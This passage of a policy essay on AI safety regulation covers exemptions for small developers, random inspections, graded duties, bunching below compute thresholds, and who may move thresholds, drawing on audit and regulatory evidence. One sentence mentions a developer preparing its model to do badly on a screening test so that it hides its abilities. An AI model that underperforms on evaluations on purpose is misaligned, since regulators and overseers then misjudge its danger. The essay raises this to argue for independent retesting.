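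So a predictable gap in scrutiny weakens a duty even when the duty itself continues. For AI developers, pausing scrutiny is still much better than pausing the duty. An auditor who does careless work in a year without inspection is breaking the rules and may be held to account when inspectors later review that work, whereas an exempt developer that skips its safeguards has broken no rule.

### Why the turn should be unpredictable

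A firm that knows when an inspection will come, or what it will cover, can also prepare just to look good to the inspectors. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth* studied the largest audit firms' inspections of their own staff. Partners could predict when they would be inspected and which of their audits the inspectors would choose, and their teams concentrated effort on that audit. The study found no matching change in the quality of the financial reports, so the extra work may have been wasted.

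Some people at the accounting firm KPMG went further and obtained the PCAOB's confidential list of planned inspections for 2016, then had staff revise the paperwork for audits the firm had already completed. The revisions substantially improved KPMG's inspection results, according to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the revisions and over cheating on training exams, as the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) announced.

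If inspections are random, a developer gains nothing by moving its risky run to a different year. Suppose a regulator draws two of the six developers each year, keeps the draw secret and includes all six in every draw. Each developer then has a one in three chance of inspection every year, so no year is safer than another for skipping safeguards.

The regulator can then set a penalty large enough to deter developers from skipping safeguards. Suppose skipping them on a run saves $500,000, a developer has a one in three chance of being inspected that year, and inspectors who visit have an 80% chance of noticing. The chance of getting caught is about 27%, so the expected penalty exceeds the savings if the fine is above $1.875 million. With a fixed rota and inspectors who look only at the current year, a developer has no chance of getting caught in an off year, so no fine would deter it from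 skipping safeguards that year.

Choosing developers to inspect purely at random has the same drawback as the yearly lottery for exemptions, since about 9% of developers would go six years without a visit. Guaranteeing every developer one visit every three years would fix that, but a developer inspected in the first year would know it wouldn't be inspected in the next two. The regulator could keep the guarantee and add a third visit each year, to a developer picked at random from the four not already on that year's list. A developer that had just been inspected would then face a 25% chance of another visit the next year. This would require 50% more visits.

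Within each firm, the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky and the rest at random, to provide "an element of unpredictability". Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to put more weight on risk. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (Ho, 2026) reports him saying that large firms work out which clients inspectors are likely to choose and "send an army of people" to review the paperwork. This is less of a problem if the reviews improve the audits, since the riskiest ones get the most care. Similarly, an AI developer that expects inspectors to examine its most dangerous model every time has a good reason to manage it carefully. Random selection is needed for the models and months that the developer thinks nobody will check.

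The choice of evaluator can also be unpredictable. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. It also asks developers to run regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and supports trials of tests by government agencies. If the agency kept the date secret, it could test a developer's security on an ordinary day.

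All of this depends on inspectors doing their job, which outsiders can find hard to judge. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, express the difficulty in a short formula:

chance of a reported deficiency = intensity of monitoring × chance that the work is deficient

If 25% of audits are deficient and inspectors report 80% of those, the reported deficiency rate is 20%. If inspectors report only 32% of them, the reported rate falls to 8%, even though the audits are no better.

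The deficiency rate at the four largest American audit firms fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in the 2025 inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall, because it came as the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The post says this is speculation, since the inspection process is confidential. But an AI regulator that relied on a few surprise visits would be open to the same suspicion and political pressure.

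Liu and Matsuno also plan to estimate how hard auditors work to avoid closer scrutiny in later years, but have no results yet. If the effect is strong, an AI regulator could visit developers with clean records less often and still keep them careful.

### The case for real turns

Rotating inspections does little for a small developer's budget, because a startup that can't afford $1.5 million a year in compliance costs still can't afford it if inspectors come less often. Supporters of true rotation can fairly reply that some duties are periodic, costly and reversible, and that excusing a developer from one of these for a year gives real relief at a small risk.

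The yearly audit is the clearest case. Suppose the regulator permanently excused two of the six developers from the $400,000 audit. Those two would each save $1.2 million every three years, while the other four would save nothing. If all six took turns being excused and had catch-up audits, each would save $300,000 over the same period. The total savings would fall from $2.4 million to $1.8 million, but no developer would have a lasting advantage over rivals with an equal claim to the exemption.

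A permanent exemption also gives exempt companies a strong interest in defending it. Under a rotation, every developer knows it will soon be audited again, so all of them have a reason to want cheap and sensible audits. They also have less reason to fight over who is exempt.

The scheduling problem doesn't rule out rotating audits either, provided the next audit also covers the year the developer missed. A risky run in the exempt year would still be audited, only later. The duties to test the model, protect its weights and report incidents stay in force throughout, so the developer isn't free to drop its safeguards in the meantime.

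On these terms, excusing an audit is close to what the PCAOB does with small firms, because the precautions continue and only the outside check is delayed. It would still be a poor choice for the protein company in the earlier example, where a fault could cause a disaster before the late audit found it.

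## Are graded duties better than a single cut-off?

Rotating audits give small developers some relief, but they don't reduce the jump in duties at the threshold, which economists call a notch. A startup whose model goes just over 10^25 FLOP still takes on every European systemic-risk duty at once. Graded duties replace the jump with several smaller steps.

Suppose the duties cost $2 million a year and start at 10^25 FLOP. A developer just below that threshold could earn an extra $1.5 million a year by training a larger model. Crossing the threshold would leave it $500,000 a year worse off, so it stays below. If the first tier of duties instead costs $500,000 a year, and the full $2 million applies only at a much higher threshold, crossing the first threshold leaves the developer $1 million a year better off, so it trains the larger model and accepts the first tier of duties.

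Tiers reduce the incentive to stay small without removing it. Suppose each 10^25 FLOP that a developer gives up costs it $1 million a year in profit. If duties costing $2 million a year all start at 10^25 FLOP, every developer that would prefer to use between 1 and 3 × 10^25 stays at the threshold. If the duties are instead split into four steps of $500,000, at 1, 3, 6 and 10 × 10^25, a developer holds back only if its preferred model is less than 0.5 × 10^25 above one of the thresholds. These four ranges are together as wide as the original one, but the average cut within them is a quarter as large. If developers' preferred sizes are evenly spread, the total compute they give up also falls to a quarter, or to one nth with n equal steps.

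Tiers also have drawbacks. The regulator has to enforce four thresholds, and developers can dispute each one. European developers are allowed to use compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so thresholds closer together than that would be meaningless. Every developer also has to work out which tier it is in, which adds a fixed cost that burdens small firms most.

The most serious drawback of graded duties is that they are weaker for mid-sized developers. A developer that wants to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have all $2 million of duties under the single cut-off, but only $1 million under the four steps. If many developers are that size, the public could be less safe. A regulator can avoid this by adding lighter tiers below the existing line instead of postponing duties above it, but smaller developers would then pay more.

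### What firms do near a line

How much this matters depends on how strongly firms respond to thresholds. The best-known evidence comes from France, where duties increase when a company reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow costlier rules on collective dismissals.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these duties from the tax records of French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms normally falls in a regular pattern as size increases. In France the pattern breaks at the threshold, with more firms than expected at 49 employees, fewer just above, and fewer large firms. A purely fixed cost would explain the excess at 49 and the gap just above it, but the shortage of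 large firms suggests a cost that grows with each worker, which the economists estimated was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, while small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without being subject to the duties.

But much of the bunching may reflect under-reporting rather than firms staying small. The tax records contain the headcount that each employer declares. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated headcount from payroll records, where mistakes can bring heavy fines, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold, and firms tended to leave out exactly as many people as they needed to reach 49. The share of firms with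 a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when actual headcount did. The firms that under-reported kept growing as fast as the others.

Garicano and colleagues say payroll data give similar estimates, because their method relies mainly on the shortage of larger firms, though they acknowledge that the jump at 50 employees is less clear in those data. The payroll evidence still weakens their conclusion, because their estimate assumes that firms above the threshold obey the rules, and many evidently didn't.

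This dispute is relevant to AI because regulators rely on the compute figures that developers report. A developer could train the model it always planned and leave some synthetic data out of its compute count. The French labour, commercial, social security and tax codes also defined a company's headcount differently, which made the legal figure hard to check. AI tiers that used a different measure at each step would also be hard to check. The size of the French losses can't be applied to AI, because AI safety duties are mostly fixed costs and don't work like a tax on each employee.

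American company law provides a cleaner test because the cut-off was introduced on a known date. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check that assessment. According to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, median audit fees in 2004 were 1.14% of revenue for the smallest listed companies that filed these reports, and 0.13% for the largest. In 2003, the SEC postponed the requirement for companies with a "public float" (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million.

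Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies below the line with similar-sized companies that had already crossed it. The second group had little reason to shrink, because a company could leave the stricter category only if its revenue and float both stayed under $25 million for two years. They also compared both groups with similar companies from 1999 to 2001, before the law existed. They found the exemption made companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to remain below $75 million the next year. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also reported more bad news and lower earnings in the quarter when their float was measured under the SEC's rules.

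Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, confirmed the bunching with a much larger set of filings, from 1993 to 2015. He found no unusual cluster near $75 million before the law. Afterwards, companies between $66 million and $75 million filed 257 more yearly reports than the 1,334 he expected, or about 19% more. He inferred that companies near the line expected the outside audit to cost them $4 million to $6 million over several years, after subtracting its benefits.

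From 2007, every company had to report on its own controls, but only those above the line needed an auditor to check them. This was a simple form of graded duties, yet companies seem to have kept bunching below the line. Dharmapala found the bunching strongest in the early years and had too little data to be sure about the later ones. A lighter duty below the line doesn't prevent bunching if the next step up is still expensive.

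Like these firms, AI companies have managers who can plan around a published number. If a revenue test covers one calendar year, a developer might also delay invoices until January, just as some companies released bad news before their float was measured. Training compute is harder to manipulate this way because the European Commission counts the cumulative total. But a listed company gives up growth that its shareholders can see, whereas an AI developer can stay below a compute threshold and improve its product in other ways.

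Bunching just below a cut-off can leave some of the harm a rule targets unregulated, as US hog farming shows. In 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its rules on manure for farms with at least 2,500 large hogs. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) compared the farm censuses of 2002 and 2007. The cut-off was the same in both years, but the distribution of farm sizes was smooth around it in 2002 and dropped sharply at it in 2007. About 8% of the farms near the cut-off that the rules could have covered avoided them by staying just below it, and in some states the figure was as high as 23%. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), a fuller analysis by the same economists, found that most of the avoidance came from new farms that started just under the cut-off, not from existing farms that shrank.

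*Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) linked records of hog farms in Iowa to downstream pollution monitors. Ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of large farms, but the study found little or no improvement in phosphorus and dissolved oxygen. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. Because mid-sized farms had multiplied, the regulation had little discernible effect on water quality overall. Chen told Ohio State University that the rule had encouraged many smaller operations to enter the industry and stay under the cutoff.

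The same could happen to an AI safety law if new developers kept entering just below its threshold. In the earlier example, forty exempt developers accounted for about 61% of the remaining risk, and adding twenty more would have offset most of what regulation achieved at the five large ones. A startup choosing the size of its first model faces much the same choice as a farmer choosing the size of a new barn, although the comparison is imperfect because a farm's manure grows with its herd, while a model's danger depends on what it can do.

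### Are AI developers bunching?

The hog and Sarbanes-Oxley studies detected bunching because they had hundreds or thousands of cases near a cut-off, before and after the rules changed. AI has far fewer cases. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, and the number above 10^26 at two. If six models were in the band just below a threshold, an excess of 19% would be about one model.

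The individual figures reported earlier don't settle the question either. Kimi K2.5 was trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 58% of the European threshold, and GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10^25, 66% of the American one. Bunching could explain both, but so could budgets, chip supply or a shift towards reinforcement learning. GPT-5 is well above the European threshold, and Grok 4 is at about five times the American one, so neither OpenAI nor xAI seems to have treated every threshold as a ceiling.

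Models might also cluster some distance below a threshold. Dharmapala found the largest cluster of companies at $69 million to $71 million, probably because managers wanted a margin in case the share price rose. A developer that wants to stay under 10^25 even if the true figure is 30% above its estimate would stop at about 7.7 × 10^24. Public estimates of compute are often too rough to distinguish a model deliberately kept under the threshold from one that its developer couldn't afford to make larger.

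There are two reasons to expect less bunching at the American threshold than at the European one. First, at Heim and Koessler's prices, $2 million of duties adds around 3% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run (about $70 million), but 29% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run (about $7 million). Second, the companies that can train at the frontier are few and under pressure to use more compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a handful of companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a developer that held its compute constant for a year would end up with a quarter of the compute of a rival that had kept pace.

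A startup that isn't competing at the frontier gives up less by staying below the threshold, and its product may not even be weaker. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer can make up for limited training by letting the model do more computation when it answers. In its example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 once it uses 10,000 times as much computation per answer. Kaplow's point that bunching can reduce harm because bunched firms produce less doesn't apply to a developer that keeps its training compute below the threshold and then uses more computation per answer.

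Better evidence may come soon. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Researchers could then look for clusters, if regulators collect compute figures from developers on both sides of each threshold.

### A ladder of duties

The FRONTIER Act already has three tiers, but revenue and spending determine which developers move above the first. A better tiered system would base a developer's duties on risk and use its resources to decide how much help it gets in meeting them.

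A graded system can still use compute to decide which developers have any duties at all. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^24 FLOP as the most cautious option, but one that may create unnecessary burdens. A threshold that low makes sense if the duties that start there cost little to meet. It would cover the protein company from the earlier examples, whose model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and developers would have little reason to keep their models just below it.

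Specialised models need separate triggers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that any one of several triggers could be enough to require an audit, with one for general capabilities and others for particular kinds of risk. A biological model could then come under the rules at 10^23 FLOP, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also suggests a lower threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation when they are used.

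| Rung | What puts a developer there | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A model above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data | Register, run a short screening test, report serious incidents |
| Transparency | Some dangerous ability in the screening test, or a very large number of users | Publish a safety framework and full test results |
| Audit | An ability that could make a serious incident much more likely | Undergo a yearly outside audit |
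| Continuous assessment | An ability that could contribute to a catastrophe | Give outside evaluators standing access |

A developer whose model has a dangerous ability must protect the weights and test the model fully before release, whichever level of duties it falls under, because theft and publication can't be undone. If these two duties applied only from the audit level up, there would be the same gap as with an exemption.

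The threshold at which audits begin needs particular care, because nobody outside the company checks what developers below it report. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied small companies that reported on their own financial controls without an auditor. The exemption saved these companies a total of $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some misreported their controls, and one cost that the researchers attribute to this, $719 million, was nearly twice the savings. An AI regulator would therefore need to spot-check some of the developers that are subject only to transparency rules.

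If duties depend on a model's abilities, bunching just below the threshold can be a good outcome. A startup that removes dangerous biology from its training data to avoid an audit has done what the regulator wants, but one that prepares its model to do badly on the screening test has only hidden the model's abilities, much like the French employers who declared 49 workers. Someone other than the developer should repeat a sample of the tests so that the regulator can tell these cases apart.

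Applied to developers from the earlier examples, the ladder gives these results:

| Developer | Rung, set by risk | Help, set by means |
|---|---|---|
| Translation company, $10M revenue | Baseline | Free screening test |
| Protein company, $10M revenue | Audit | Paid audit and a grant for security |
| Phone maker, $50B revenue, 100 million users | Transparency | None |
| Frontier laboratory, no revenue, $2B yearly spending | Continuous assessment | None |

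The first two companies are the same size but have very different duties. The laboratory has the heaviest duties although it earns nothing, and it gets no help because it can afford to meet them.

### Helping developers comply

Under graded duties, the protein company may still be unable to pay its compliance bill. Four alternatives to an exemption could reduce the burden, each by changing costs in a different way. Suppose the company's bill of $1.5 million a year consists of $500,000 for security, $500,000 for designing and running tests, $400,000 for an audit and $100,000 for paperwork. As before, the duties prevent $2.5 million in expected harm a year.

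| Option | Company pays per year | Expected harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties, no help | $1.5M | $2.5M |
| Exemption | Nothing | Nothing |
| Phase-in, while it lasts | Nothing | Nothing |
| Simplified forms | $1.45M | $2.5M |
| Shared evaluator | $1.05M | $2.5M |
| Public payment for the audit | $1.1M | $2.5M |
| The last three together | $0.6M | $2.5M |

A phase-in gives new entrants time before the duties start. Newly public American companies can skip the auditor's check of their internal controls for up to five years (freewritings.law, 2018). France changed its rules in 2019 so that some duties, including profit-sharing, apply only after a company has been above the threshold for five years in a row. This spares companies that cross the threshold briefly, and Askenazy and colleagues expect it to remove one motive for under-reporting.

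A five-year phase-in is far too long for AI. If compute keeps doubling every six months, frontier models will use about a thousand times as much by the end of it. A phase-in also suits new companies least, although it is meant for them, because a new company's first model may be its most dangerous. A new developer could reasonably wait six months or a year for its first audit, as long as it tests and protects its model from the start. Delaying those duties as well would in effect exempt the developer from them.

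**Simplified forms** save developers money without reducing safety if they cut only repetition, such as reporting the same test results to three agencies. In the example, they halve the company's paperwork costs, a worthwhile but small saving of $50,000. Saving more would probably mean leaving out information the regulator needs.

A shared evaluator can save much more. If ten developers each spend $500,000 on similar tests, they spend $5 million in total. If one evaluator could design and run the tests for all ten for $500,000 in total, each would pay $50,000. That figure is optimistic because each model still has to be tested separately, but developers can share the fixed cost of designing the tests. Besides simpler forms, this is the only option that reduces the total cost of compliance instead of moving it to someone else.

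If a shared evaluator overlooks a danger, it will overlook it in all ten models. Developers could also learn to pass a test that never changes. The evaluator should therefore vary its tests. Developers with unusual models will still need specialists, and the protein company would save less than the amount in the table if nobody else made similar models.

Paying for audits with public money keeps the audits but moves their cost to taxpayers. It could also improve them, because the public body that pays could choose the auditor. The regulator would have to set fees, though, since neither the developer nor the auditor would have much reason to keep them low.

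Government help can also create a notch. If the government paid the whole $400,000 for companies with up to $20 million in revenue and nothing above that, a company that earned one dollar more would lose the full amount. Askenazy and colleagues found some sign of this in France, where companies with fewer than 50 employees also qualify for certain exemptions from social security contributions. Social security costs rose slightly when firms declared 50 employees, so losing these exemptions may be another reason to declare 49.

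Subsidies are easier to grade than duties, because paying half the cost of an audit still helps a company, while half an audit is useless. For an audit that costs $400,000, the government could pay the full fee for companies with revenue up to $20 million and reduce its share steadily to zero at $100 million. A company would then lose $5,000 in support for each extra $1 million it earned, which is too little to discourage growth.

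With simpler forms, shared tests and a paid audit, the protein company's bill falls from 15% of its revenue to 6%, which is still a far larger share than a large company pays. Most of the remaining cost is security, so a grant for small developers with dangerous models should cover that first.

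## How can an exemption be kept from outlasting its reason?

Graded duties go out of date if their thresholds never change. Each year, growing budgets and cheaper chips push more developers over a fixed compute threshold, while better methods let developers build dangerous models below it. A startup exempt in 2026 because its model could do little harm might still be exempt in 2029 with a dangerous one.

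### Dangerous abilities below the line

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the same ability in 2029 takes:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is well below both the European and American thresholds. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the figure is 4.6 × 10^23. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the run's cost would drop from $70 million to $2.6 million in the threefold case and to about $320,000 in the sixfold case, even if chips got no cheaper.

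Nobody knows the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six a year, taken from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has the widest survey, with estimates from 1.1 to 300. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

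The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. Most studies compare models' release dates, training compute and test scores, but developers often keep their compute secret, and tests that distinguished between the models of 2022 are too easy for those of 2026. A few odd data points can then produce absurd estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of one of its methods could yield an estimated improvement of about 244 million times (5^12) a year.

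Researchers also measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of about 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after dividing out cheaper hardware, so it measures the cost of using a model rather than training one. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI development. It looks at the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. This is the most relevant measure for an exemption, because a small developer is usually catching up with what others have already done, but the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the different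 levels.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in 2029 | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3 times (*The Price of Progress*) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times (top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

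Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In an example Epoch AI takes from the study, a modern transformer is 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, dangerous abilities will reach small training runs more slowly than the averages suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any threshold, and left out better training data, which Epoch AI's author thinks accounts for much of the progress.

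If Epoch AI's interval is right, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 could take between 8 × 10^20 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in 2029. That range is too wide for a law to lower its threshold by a fixed percentage each year. A regulator would do better to test each year what the strongest models below the threshold can do. *The Closing Window* predicts that even this will eventually stop working, because compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

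### More developers above the line

A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Suppose a startup always trains with half a percent of the compute of the largest run, and that the largest run in 2026 uses 10^27 FLOP. Its model would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027 and 1.25 × 10^26 in 2028. The startup would cross the European threshold within a year and the American one within two, without getting any closer to the frontier.

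Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so it will be hard for every developer to keep multiplying its compute by five a year. But cheaper chips alone would let developers with less money reach the threshold. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost just under $10 million in 2030.

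*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts how many models will cross each threshold. It projects the total compute available for AI, growing about 4.1 times a year, sets aside a share for training, and divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. A thousand runs of this calculation, with varying assumptions, give a range for each year:

| Models by the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
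|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The yearly additions grow too. In the median forecast, 22 models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

The latest public count is too old to test most of this. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models, the newest from about mid-2025, and another 22 that might be above that threshold. So by mid-2025 the count had reached the low end of the range forecast for the end of the year. Only two listed models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, one fewer than the low end of the year-end forecast for that level. The list omits Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26.

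A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is close to the 24 in the other forecast, but both rely on the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both forecasts count models rather than developers, so a company with five large models appears five times. Most of the models on Epoch AI's list come from rich companies such as Google and OpenAI. The forecasts show that regulators will have more models to supervise, but not how many small firms will have duties under the rules.

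Raising the compute threshold to help small developers could exempt capable models. A startup that spends just under $10 million on a 10^26 FLOP training run in 2030 will probably get a more capable model than a large company got for $70 million in 2024. A subsidy, or a higher revenue threshold for the most expensive duties, could help that startup without exempting its model.

### A line that moves with the frontier

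Current law sets absolute thresholds, which are fixed numbers of operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* contrasts these with "frontier-connected" thresholds, which depend on the largest model so far. For example, a regulator could note the largest training run every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. The median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, steady enough for a regulator to plan its staffing, although the 90% range runs from 6 to 35.

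A relative line suits rules meant for the leading developers, such as a duty to share research on new risks. It works badly as a limit on danger because it rises with the largest run. Suppose the line is a tenth of the largest run, and that run uses 10^27 FLOP in 2026. The line is then 10^26. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it reaches 1.25 × 10^29 in 2029 and the line reaches 1.25 × 10^28. A model trained with 10^28 FLOP is then exempt, even though it used 100 times the 2026 line. If methods also improve threefold a year, that model is about as capable as one trained with 2,700 times the 2026 line using 2026 methods.

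Relative thresholds are also harder to plan around. A developer can't be sure it is exempt until it knows what its rivals have trained, and they may keep that secret. One company's enormous training run would also exempt other developers without making their models any safer.

The version of SB 1047 that California's state senate passed in May 2024 would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP and also any model that used enough compute to be expected to match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 on common tests, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI. As methods improved, the law would have reached smaller training runs without anyone amending it. But developers would have had to predict their test results, and might have disagreed about which tests counted.

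After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this clause with the $100 million cost test. The earlier version covered any model that met either the compute or the ability condition, so the ability clause could bring in models below the compute threshold. The final version required a model to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds, so the cost test could only exclude models.

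### Who may move the line

| Regime | Who can move the compute line | In which direction | Can a regulator add one model below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down | Yes |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice | Up or down | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An official in the Commerce Department | Up only | No |

The European Commission has the broadest powers. It can amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and it can designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Commission weighs factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. Designation helps when progress is uneven, because the Commission can regulate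 one unusually dangerous model without imposing duties on every other model of that size. But the Commission has to know that the model exists and what it can do.

California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider whether developers can work out their status before training, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Its recommendations must also align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. Only the legislature can change the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the policy for years.

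The department's instructions favour a higher threshold because they require it to keep the definitions focused on models "at the frontier" and on "well-resourced" developers. If a small developer's model became as dangerous as a frontier model of three years earlier, the model would not be at the frontier and the developer would not be well-resourced. Advice that followed the instructions closely could therefore leave the developer exempt.

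The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but that clause doesn't let the official lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether to raise them. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published.

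### The case for and against an upward-only power

Letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it gives small developers certainty. A startup planning a two-year project below the threshold, and its investors, know that no official can impose new duties on it halfway through. Placing a burden on people whom Congress chose to leave out is also a bigger step than relieving people of one, and it arguably belongs to elected legislators.

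Letting an agency lower thresholds also raises practical problems. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill gives the new office no budget and no special authority to hire experts. Such an office might struggle to oversee even the developers already covered. American judges also no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and they expect clear permission from Congress for major decisions, so an agency that stretched its powers to cover more developers could lose in court. That legal risk is a reason for Congress to grant the power to lower thresholds explicitly rather than omit it.

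The main argument against letting an official only raise the compute threshold is that better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower it. The FRONTIER Act requires the official to aim for thresholds that cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. An official who found a catastrophic risk at 10^25 FLOP would have to consider it but couldn't lower the threshold to cover it.

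Other parts of the bill would make the gap worse. States could not fill it with their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports. The Commerce Department's power to suspend a model wouldn't help either, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it as covering frontier models, which excludes models below 10^26 FLOP. It is also unclear whether the official could reverse a mistaken increase. Congress would have to act each time, and it has not yet passed a law of this kind.

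Leaving the threshold too high can also be harder to undo than lowering it too far. A regulator can raise a threshold that makes some developers pay for unnecessary compliance, but an exempt developer may publish a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

Letting the regulator raise thresholds but not lower them is therefore reasonable for the money tests, since inflation and growing budgets only give reasons to raise them, but it suits compute badly. Congress could let the regulator apply the rules to individual models below the compute threshold after testing them, as the European Commission can, and reserve for itself the power to lower the threshold for everyone. This would answer most of the worry about startups.

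### The Small Quantities Protocol

Nuclear inspectors have already had to fix an exemption that was too generous. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Many of these states have no reactor and hardly any nuclear material. In the 1970s, the agency began to offer them a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspended most of the reporting and inspection rules. To qualify, a state had to stay below limits such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium, and have no material in a nuclear facility. The reasoning, as with the translation company in the earlier example, was that full inspections would cost money and find almost nothing.

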